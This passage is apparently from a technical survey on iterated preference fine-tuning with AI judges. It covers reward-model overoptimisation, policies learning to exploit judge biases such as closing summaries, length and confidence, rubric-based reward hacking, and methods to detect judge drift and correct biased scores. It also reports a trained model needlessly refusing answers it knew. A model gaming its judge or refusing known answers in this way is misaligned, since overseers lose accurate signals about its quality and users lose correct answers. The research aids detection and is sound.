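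The judge's rate of agreement with people did not show that training had changed the judge. Among pairs of human-written arguments that it could settle both before and after training, the judge chose the argument people preferred 82% of the time at both points. But the share of pairs it could not settle rose from 34% to 47%, mostly because its verdict more often depended on the order of the arguments. The policy had become less consistent as a judge even though its answers to moral questions had become more consistent.

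The experiment doesn't show that self-judging caused these changes, because no run used a fixed judge for comparison. A fixed judge of argument quality might have rewarded the same confident style. The researchers also trained each version only once, and no people evaluated the trained model's arguments.

### A stronger judge that stays the same

A fixed judge can't acquire new preferences from the policy, so developers may prefer to choose the best judge they can afford and keep it unchanged. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge whose verdicts best match trusted ones on a test set can be the wrong choice.

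The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used each judge to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect.

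| Judge | Agreement | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimisation |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a scoring guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Overoptimisation |
| 4B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Gold score kept rising |
| 8B, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Gold score kept rising |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Overoptimisation |

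A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with the gold judge would have picked the 14B judge with the scoring guide, which led to overoptimisation. The 4B judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning and the 8B judge trained only with reinforcement learning agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but only the 4B judge led to steadily rising gold scores. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

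A judge's accuracy on a test set probably doesn't predict how well it will work in training, because the test set contains ordinary answers, while a policy in training moves towards answers that its judge overrates. A judge can be accurate on nearly all ordinary answers and still have a weakness that the policy will learn to exploit. Developers can test for such weaknesses by training a small policy against each candidate judge and scoring its answers with a more trusted one.

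However, Liu and colleagues found that some answers with high gold scores were not good, so someone needs to read the answers as well. Like Wolf and colleagues' experiment, theirs can't test for biases in the gold judge itself.

Self-judging can work better than using a larger outside judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also tried replacing the policy's own verdicts with those of a 34-billion-parameter reward model. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was lower with the reward model (24.6%) than with self-judging (27.9%), perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

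Judging with reasoning also takes a lot of compute. At the highest setting, the 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict. When Liu and colleagues reduced this to about 200 tokens, the policies were generally weaker, and at about 43 tokens overoptimisation was more severe. The reasoning judges needed 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, as many as training the policy did. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long, because the judge had to compare every answer with every other in its group.

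### Comparing the options

When labellers share a bias, the choice of starting model and reference matters more than how often developers refit the reward model. The safest default in the evidence so far is to restart from the original model and use it as the reference for the penalty. Pooling the labels recovers some of what restarting loses. Changing the judge helps with other problems, as the table shows.

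| Choice | What it protects against | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge:** same reward model every round | Changes in the judge's preferences | Errors on unfamiliar answers; bias in the original labels | Lowest, since it needs no new labels |
| **Judge:** reward model refitted on the newest labels | Errors on unfamiliar answers | Bias in the new labels; errors from limited data | New labels every round |
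| **Judge:** reward model refitted on all labels | Errors on unfamiliar answers and from limited data | Bias in any round's labels, including bias since corrected | New labels and longer reward-model training |
| **Judge:** the policy itself | Shortage of human labels | Biases that grow as the judge changes | Many verdicts per prompt (77 in Meta-Rewarding) |
| **Judge:** fixed model that reasons first | Some overoptimisation; changes in the judge's preferences | The judge's own biases; poor answers that it overrates | Up to as much computing as training the policy |
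| **Restart:** original model, with the reference reset | Build-up of bias and overoptimisation over rounds | Bias from the current round | Each round repeats earlier learning |
| **Restart:** between the last round's start and its result | Part of the build-up | Runs that have already overoptimised badly | Another setting to tune |
| **Restart:** last policy | Loss of what earlier rounds taught | Build-up of bias and overoptimisation | No repeated learning, but mistakes are hard to undo |

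## Monitoring a run: has the model changed, or the judge?

After each round, developers need to know whether the policy's answers have improved. The training judge's score is easy to record but hard to interpret, because it rises when the answers get better, when the policy learns to write answers that the judge overrates, and when the judge becomes more lenient.

An auditor can tell whether the model or the judge has changed by recording other measures alongside the judge's scores. The policy should answer the same held-out prompts each time, because an easier batch of prompts would also raise the scores.

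| Record each round | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's average score | Whether training is raising the reward | Whether the answers are better |
| Average score from a gold judge, a more trusted judge kept out of training | Whether the training judge overrates the new answers | Biases that both judges share |
| KL divergence from the original model | How far the policy has moved | Whether the move was an improvement |
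| Share of answers with each known trait | Whether a suspected bias is spreading | Traits that nobody has listed |
| Training judge's scores on an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have scored | Whether the judge has changed | Biases that the judge has always had |
| Fresh human comparisons | Whether people prefer the current answers | Biases that people share with the judge |

### When the judge's score and the gold score diverge

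In the best-known measurements of this problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, because enough human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the gold judge rose, peaked and fell. Wolf and colleagues later tried to reduce this overoptimisation by refitting the reward model.

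With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then

gain in gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors erode that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Stopping slightly late loses little of the gain, since under the formula the policy still has 92% of its best gain at twice the KL divergence of the peak. At 7.4 times the peak's divergence, the whole gain is gone.

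*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found the same rise and fall with open models, including when a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

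A developer who knows where earlier runs peaked can stop the next one at a similar KL divergence, but only if the training method and the amount of data are similar too. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for the same improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only roughly doubles that limit. Their experiments used best-of-N and a simulated ideal round, not actual training.

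KL divergence is a poor detector of any single bias. In the running example, closing summaries rise from 20% to 75% over five rounds, but this adds only 0.71 to the divergence. Nobody would notice that in a total of about 200, like the one in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

### Choosing a gold judge

Overoptimisation also occurs when a language model judges answers against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to a separate benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. The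 gold judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it only for periodic checks.

Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the gold judge couldn't produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve by a constant. This holds if the judge is uniformly harsh or lenient, but not if it rewards a trait that becomes more common during training. If the gold judge in the running example also gave summaries an extra 0.5, its average score would rise by 0.5 × (75.3% − 20%) ≈ 0.28 over five rounds with no change in quality. That rise would hide any real decline smaller than 0.28. A gold judge that penalized summaries would instead show a decline that hadn't happened. The researchers acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change with the policy, so they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited, and found template-like shortcuts.

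The gold judge should therefore have as little in common with the training judge as possible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training on medical consultations that raised the answers' coverage by five points and lowered their appropriateness by 28. A judge from the same model family as the training judge also found damage, but less. Giving both judges the same list of criteria can hide problems too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list and the original model when they didn't. An auditor should run the gold judge without the list at least some of the time.

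The same paper tracks how much of the policy's apparent progress is false. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed below 30% and showed no upward trend. The weak judge's score did not indicate when to stop training, since it was highest at or near the end of every run.

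*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the criteria in its instructions, and the auditor calculates how much less probable those answers would be without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

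### Counting traits

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. An auditor can estimate how much of a rise in reward comes from a known trait by multiplying the trait's bonus by the change in the share of responses that have it. For summaries, this gives the 0.28 calculated above, which would explain nearly all of a rise of 0.3 log-odds units in the judge's average reward over the five rounds, but most of a rise of 2 would have another cause.

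A large bias shows up in one round. With 1,000 answers before the round and 1,000 after it, a rise from 20% to 29.2% is almost five times its standard error. A bonus of 0.05 would raise the share to only 20.8% in the first round, well within sampling noise. After five rounds the share would be 24.3%, or 2.3 standard errors above the start. So the auditor should compare each round with the original model, not just with the previous round.

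These counts cover only the traits on the auditor's list. Reading a few dozen random answers each round is probably the simplest way to find new traits.

### Has the judge changed?

The measures so far assume that the training judge stays the same. But developers who use a judge hosted by a provider may receive a new version, sometimes without notice, and Sunkavalli's essay audit showed how far an update can shift a judge's severity. Similarly, when language models reviewed conference papers in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance can't explain these drops.

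If a judge becomes stricter between rounds, developers may discard a good policy. If it becomes more lenient, they may keep a bad one.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a changed judge from a changed system. Li designed it for companies that monitor a finished product, but in a training loop the policy can take the product's place. The current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every fifth new answer. Because the anchors and their human scores never change, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the human ones.

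Individual gaps vary, so the auditor needs a test that separates a real change from chance. Auditors usually compare recent scores with the original average at the 5% significance level, and repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. Each repetition makes a false alarm more likely, and twenty independent tests would produce at least one 64% of the time.

Li's alternative is a betting test. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each anchor's new score arrives, bets that the judge has become stricter. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long the betting continues. The auditor can therefore check the total after every bet without raising the risk of a false alarm.

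Here is one bet, with scores that run from 0 to 1. Li converts each gap to g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2. Suppose the judge originally matched people on average, so the average g was 0.50. People gave one anchor 0.75, and the judge now gives it 0.55, so g = 0.40. With a stake of 1, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + 1 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 1.10

If the judge had given the anchor 0.95 instead, g would have been 0.60 and the gambler would have lost 10%. If every anchor gave a gain of 10%, the gambler's total would pass 100 units after 49 bets, or about 245 new answers. Real scores produce both gains and losses, so detection usually takes longer.

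Li's main experiment ran ten such bets in parallel, because the answers had scores on five criteria and the judge could become stricter or more lenient on each. With the alarm set at 100 units, the chance that any of the ten bets raises a false alarm is at most 10%.

### Deciding which one to blame

A second betting test follows the new answers and raises an alarm if their scores fall. Li combines the two alarms as follows:

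- If neither goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off first, or no more than W answers after the other alarm, the judge has changed.
- If the alarm for new answers goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W answers, the system has changed.

The waiting period W matters because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and the alarm on those scores may go off first.

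Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries of online posts, with 60 runs for each condition. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge without notice. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but this is partly because the new judge was more lenient and the alarm for new answers responds only to falling scores.

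A stricter prompt for the same judge was a harder test, since it lowered scores just as a worse product would. On chatbot answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with W = 300, compared with 91 with W = 50. It was correct in every run on summaries, where the prompt had a larger effect. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. An auditor who gets this verdict therefore can't assume that the policy hasn't become worse.

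When nothing had changed, the usual rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers, and the betting test did so in 3%.

With too few anchors, the method can miss a change in the judge or, worse, attribute it to the system. With 50 anchors and one re-score per 20 answers, it detected only 4 of the 60 silent replacements on chatbot answers. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, the same set-up attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Developers who train in separate rounds can avoid relying on which alarm goes off first by re-scoring every anchor before each round.

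### What kind of change it is

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, suggest checking the anchors for three problems:

- **Lost resolution.** The judge gives most answers the same score. Developers should stop using it.
- **A new order.** The judge now ranks the answers differently. No conversion of the old scores can fix this, so developers should rescore everything or keep the old version.
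- **A general shift.** All scores move but their order stays the same. Developers can adjust for the shift, or ignore it if the loop only compares answers.

The average score alone can't show whether the model or the judge has changed. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93% of research proposals the same score. It was also more lenient on average, so an auditor who looked only at the average might have subtracted a constant and missed the identical scores. The new version's scores still separated good code reviews from bad ones, so the anchors need to resemble the loop's own prompts. They should also include ordinary answers as well as constructed ones. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's constructed anchors, but by only 0.11 on a broader sample.

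A judge's average score can also stay the same while the bonus it gives for summaries doubles. If the loop compares answers, the auditor should therefore repeat the matched-pair test for each suspected trait whenever the judge re-scores the anchors.

Recording the judge's version name may not be enough to rule out a change in the judge. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied agents that adapt while in use. Each agent changes only how often it uses each of 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step or drawing analogies, and favours those that win the evaluator's comparisons. This isn't fine-tuning, because the underlying model stays the same, but the evaluator's preferences can still build up over many rounds.

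Liu measured how far strategies learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, on a scale where 0 means no effect. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, although the version name had not changed. Liu attributes the difference to a silent update, but the effect was again about 1 or higher when Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through a different access provider. The zeros may have come from the first provider or a technical fault. The audit also used only 16 tasks.

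Liu recommends recording the evaluator's version and date, using evaluators from at least two model families, and repeating the measurements every month. In a training loop, it makes more sense to repeat them before every round.

### What anchors miss

Anchors can show that a judge has changed, but not that the policy has learned to satisfy a bias the judge always had. In the running example, the anchors are old answers, so the judge's scores on them and its agreement with people about them stay the same however common summaries become in new answers.

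To find this kind of problem, people need to judge current answers. Each round, the auditor picks prompts at random and shows people two unlabeled answers to each, one from the current policy and one from the original model, in random order. The training judge compares the same kinds of pairs. If it prefers the current policy clearly more often than people do, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge.

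After five rounds of the running example, with quality unchanged, the judge prefers the current policy's answer in 56.8% of pairs and people prefer it in 50%. If the judge compares enough pairs to make its rate precise, about 420 human comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference, those comparisons would cost about $420 or more.

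An auditor who already suspects that the judge favors summaries needs only about 125 comparisons, provided they are all pairs in which the current answer has a summary and the original doesn't. The judge prefers the current answer in 62% of those pairs, and people still prefer it in 50%. The random sample is also worth collecting because it can reveal biases that nobody suspected.

Comparing each policy with the one from the previous round would be far less effective. Between rounds four and five, the share of summaries rises from 65% to 75%, so the judge prefers the newer answer in only 51.3% of pairs. Detecting that would take about 12,000 human comparisons.

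If people share the judge's bias, asking them narrower questions may help. Someone who likes a tidy ending may still admit that the last paragraph adds nothing if asked about it.

### Reading the signals together

The table lists common patterns. Measures that a row doesn't mention are steady or unavailable.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score and human preference for the current policy both rise | Real improvement | Continue, and keep counting traits |
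| Training judge's score rises while the gold score falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the policy with the highest gold score, and read later answers for new traits |
| A trait's log-odds rise by a similar amount each round | A constant bias that builds up | Measure the trait's bonus, and check whether the reference model moves each round |
| Both judges prefer the current policy but people don't | A bias that both judges share | Choose a different gold judge, and find out what the two judges are rewarding |
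| All anchor scores shift but keep their order | A change in the judge's severity | Continue if the loop compares answers scored by the same version; otherwise recalibrate |
| Anchors change order, or the bonus in matched pairs changes | A change in the judge's preferences | Restore the old version, or rescore the data before training |
| Most anchors get the same score | A judge that no longer distinguishes answers | Stop using the judge |
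| Training judge's score falls on the same prompts | A worse policy, or a change in the judge too small for the anchors to detect | Have one version of the judge rescore old and new answers together, then ask people to compare them |
| KL divergence rises but no score improves | Changes that neither judge rewards | Stop the round, and read a sample of answers |

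## Correcting the judge's scores

Once an auditor knows that a judge rewards something other than quality, developers can try to correct its scores before using them in the next round of training. Calibrating the judge on anchors helps with severity, and scoring each criterion in a separate call helps with halo, but neither stops the judge from giving extra credit for closing summaries. Correcting that bias requires several raters or judges, access to the judge's internals, or more human labels.

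A correction that works on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training, so the best evidence comes from policies trained against the corrected judge. Most of the methods below lack such evidence.

### Adjusting human labels

The cheapest correction reuses ratings that developers already have. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to ratings from an early OpenAI experiment with RLHF. Fifteen raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways, but also people and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences.

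Most raters were close to average in severity. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Rater 10, one of the severe raters, also kept to the middle of the scale, a habit called *centrality*. The model can detect centrality because it estimates the steps τ(k) separately for each rater, and the estimated steps lie far apart when a rater seldom gives very low or very high marks.

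The adjustment changed which models looked best. By raw score, the top two models were trained on human-written summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback took the top two places, ahead of even the human-written summaries themselves. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored the new top model.

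The rater profiles are more convincing than the new ranking. The researchers couldn't estimate one model for all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model to each. Separate models don't share a zero point unless the analyst links them. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's marks by a similar amount. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and didn't train a policy on the adjusted labels.

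In a fine-tuning loop, this adjustment would help most when different raters score the two answers in a pair, since a rater's severity cancels out when the same rater scores both.

Removing a bonus for summaries would still require the extra term b·x in the rater model and outside evidence of which raters treat summaries correctly.

### Averaging several judges

Averaging several judges' scores removes only the biases they don't share. Suppose three judges give closing summaries bonuses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average score contains a bonus of 0.5, so one round with η = 1 still raises the share of responses with summaries from 20% to 29.2%. Adding more judges of the same kind would bring the average bonus closer to 0.5. If the three bonuses were 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, they would cancel and the share would stay at 20%.

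The result also depends on how developers combine the judges. The table assumes that the answers are equally good and that the judges vote independently.

| Method | Bonus for summaries | Share after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 | 29.2% |
| Majority vote | 0.75 | 34.6% |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 23.4% |
| Lowest score, if the judge with the 0.8 bonus is also 2 units more severe | 0.8 | 35.7% |

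A majority vote also makes verdicts about quality more decisive, so it acts much like a higher η. If developers take the lowest score instead, and one judge is much more severe than the others, that judge's score is always the lowest and only its bias affects the result. Developers should therefore adjust for severity before taking the lowest score.

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models trained on the same labels from different random seeds. Taking the lowest score, or penalising disagreement, nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. These methods help with chance fitting errors, which differ from model to model, but not with a bias in the labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error all judges share changes their average without making them disagree.

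Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes on a standard preference test. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Gemini models. At that correlation, averaging five judges reduces error only as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones, and even a very large panel is equivalent to only 2.4. Leading models and open-weight models shared fewer errors with each other than within their own groups, so a panel that includes both is probably better.

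### Taking turns

A panel of five judges normally costs five times as much as one judge. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, avoid this cost by having the judges take turns. They shuffle the questions and pass the answers to the judges in a fixed rotation, one judge per answer. Each judge then scores an equal share, and the differences in average severity cancel in the overall score. If N is the number of verdicts, the variance from judging and answer generation is

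random assignment: (σ²(answers) + σ²(judges) + σ²(noise)) / N

rotation: (σ²(answers) + σ²(noise)) / N

The middle term disappears because no judge scores more answers than another.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with five language models that served as both judges and contestants. On a benchmark of 80 conversational questions, with five verdicts per question, rotation reduced the variance by about 27–40% compared with random assignment. A single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, compared with 33% for random assignment, 27% when all five judges scored the same answer, and 20% for rotation. On a mental-health benchmark, a single judge disagreed with the panel in 20% of trials, while the three multi-judge methods always agreed with the panel.

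These tests use the panel's own average as the standard, so they can't detect a bias that all five judges share. Zhu and colleagues designed the method for ranking finished models and didn't train a policy with it.

In a training loop, developers would need to have one judge score every answer to a given prompt and rotate judges only between prompts, so that severity still cancels within each pair. The three judges in the example would then produce comparisons with an overall bonus of about 0.49, nearly the same as averaging them, with a third as many judge calls.

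### Policies trained against panels

In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, starting from a benchmark score of 0.257. Training against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised the score to 0.296, and training against DeepSeek-V3.1 raised it to 0.338. Training against the average of the two judges raised it to only 0.307, so adding the weaker judge gave a worse result than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

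The panel did better when the researchers ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. If the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced the answer's reward with the average for its group, so it had no effect on training. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. Their best result, 0.364, came from a pair that included GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, so some of that gain may reflect its own preferences, which isn't a concern for the 0.347 result.

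Ignoring disagreements between two judges can't remove a preference they share, and both may prefer longer answers. When four judges were each used alone for training, the average answer length rose from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742.

The judges shared a bias in an experiment that Yue and Vance (2026) describe in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. At a strict threshold, the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B could name 187 of these capitals, none of which appeared in its training questions. After training, it refused to name 89–98% of them, depending on the judge.

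A majority vote of five judges barely helped. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had given correctly before training. Judges from four labs had rejected many of the same correct answers.

The policy's behavior was also more extreme than the judges' verdicts. Llama refused to name 62–95% of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted, so testing the judge on fixed answers would have understated the damage. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" also didn't reveal the problem. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the correct answer for 95% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it hadn't forgotten them.

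Yue and Vance got better results without a judge by rewarding the model for giving its most frequent answer from before training, and for saying "I don't know" where its earlier answers disagreed. This worked almost as well as training with the correct answers, and the models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals. But the method needs answers short enough to count matches, which rules out most uses of preference fine-tuning.

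### Removing a bias from inside a reward model

If developers can access a reward model's internals, they can try to remove a bias directly. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took the average h for answers with a trait, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with the trait. They then removed that direction from every answer:

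h(new) = h − α (p·h) p

α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the last step multiplies h by fixed weights w, as in most reward models, the correction changes the reward by −α (p·h)(w·p). Suppose w·p is 0.25 and adding a summary raises p·h by 2. The summary's bonus is 0.5, and the correction removes all of it when α is 1. But if good answers also have a higher p·h than bad ones, the correction removes some of the reward for quality too.

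Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on a major benchmark.

| Bias | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favoured long answers; several newer ones preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones | Smaller |
| Uncertainty | All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Smaller in all five |
| Position | Results varied by 2–28% with the position of the correct answer | Smaller in three models |
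| Agreement with the user | Models accepted a user's wrong answer on 24–63% of questions that they otherwise got right | Harmful agreement fell only at the expense of helpful agreement or with other trade-offs |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlation with reward, about 0.1 on average | Fein and colleagues consider the bias too complex for this method |

The corrections had little effect on accuracy. On a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after correcting for length, for position, or for all three biases together, and didn't change after correcting for uncertainty. Fein and colleagues show that the losses were below 5 percentage points, but that is a loose limit, since the top five models on the test's leaderboard differ by only about 5 points.

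The best correction strength varies between models. In a test of whether a reward model preferred statements of high confidence when it was right, a full correction raised one model's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

Fein and colleagues also used the length correction to choose the best of 64 answers. It improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models and raised average accuracy in mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. This test is closer to training than one on a fixed set of pairs, but they didn't train a policy.

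### How one correction can strengthen another bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this method again, along with an earlier one that fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. Subtracting the curve reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The overall figure was misleading because training depends on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

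Removing one bias can also strengthen the effect of another. Suppose the judge gives a bonus of 0.5 for summaries and another 0.5 for a confident tone. Initially, 60% of answers without summaries sound confident, but only 20% of those with summaries do. One round raises the overall share of confident answers from 52% to 61%. If developers remove only the bonus for summaries, the same round raises it to 64%, because the judge no longer favours answers with summaries, which sound confident less often.

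The paper proves that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias, even if the auditor knows each answer's true quality. This is because the same corrected reward can have different effects on different starting policies. None of the 30 published works it reviews reports enough evidence to rule out this problem. It recommends testing a corrected reward on at least two starting models, using best-of-N or a short training run, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

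### Training a judge to ignore a trait

Another approach is to train the judge on examples where the trait is misleading. Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, had GPT-4o write wrong answers that prominently displayed a trait, such as an authoritative citation, then trained judges to prefer the correct answers. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, adding a trait to the worse answer made 31.2% of correct verdicts wrong after ordinary training, but 9.3% after this training. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 79.8% to 77.2%.

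The new judge may have overcorrected. Its accuracy was 83.7% on the altered pairs, higher than on the originals. A judge that ignored the traits should be about equally accurate on both. In much of the training data, the trait appeared only in the wrong answer, so the judge could have learned to penalise it. If it did, a matched-pair test would give a negative b. The judge was tested on fixed pairs, so these results don't show what a policy would learn from it.

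*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained policies with PPO, using reward models corrected for length. It reports that the correction did not harm the policies' reasoning or knowledge. That is encouraging, though the correction could still have increased some other bias.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of overcorrection in a trained policy. Its original reward favoured short answers, and training without correction shortened the policy's answers by 35.2%. Three increasingly strong corrections changed answer length by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. Even the full correction left some dependence on length, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect answers, and the policy exploited it. Yet the fully corrected reward produced the best score on a mathematics competition, 29.2% compared with 25.0% for a policy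 trained with every correct answer. Developers therefore can't choose the strength of a correction by length alone.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Human labels are the most direct way to correct a judge, but their effect depends on which verdicts they replace. In one of Yue and Vance's tests, manually changing the verdicts on twelve questions about the capitals of former states, out of 750 training questions, cut Llama's refusals from 90% to 5%. A person checking 100 questions at random would see, on average, only one or two of those twelve.

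*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get more from a small set of human labels. The method chooses which pairs the judge should compare, then combines the judge's verdicts with the human labels. It models the judge's log-odds as people's log-odds plus a deviation, which can include a bonus for summaries, and estimates the two terms together.

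Estimating people's preferences separately from the judge's biases requires pairs in which the features they reward don't always appear together. Suppose people value answers that cite sources, and the judge also gives a bonus for summaries. If the answer with sources always has the summary, only the sum of the two effects can be estimated from the judge's verdicts. If the summary is in the other answer half the time, the two effects can be estimated independently. With an 80:20 split, 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the information about sources remains, so 1,000 verdicts provide about as much information as 640 from a balanced split. Du and colleagues choose the pairs that leave the most information after this loss, giving priority to preferences that would change the policy most.

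They tested the method on 49,635 archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts. They measured error by how far the resulting policy would be from one based on a larger set of human preferences. The method reduced this error by 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignored the judge's deviation when choosing pairs, and by 18.9% compared with a standard statistical design. But the resulting reward predicted people's choices with 58.27% accuracy, only slightly better than the 58.22% achieved when the pairs were chosen at random.

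The method also needs a good description of how the judge tends to differ from people. Du and colleagues learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons, which they didn't count in the budgets above. In a simulation, the simpler design did better when there was too little earlier data, and the new one was ahead only with about twice as many earlier comparisons as new verdicts. A team with a new judge may therefore have to collect many human labels before the method saves any. Du and colleagues computed the policies in these tests from the reweighting formula for an ideal round and didn't train a language model on the result.

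## Correcting the training objective

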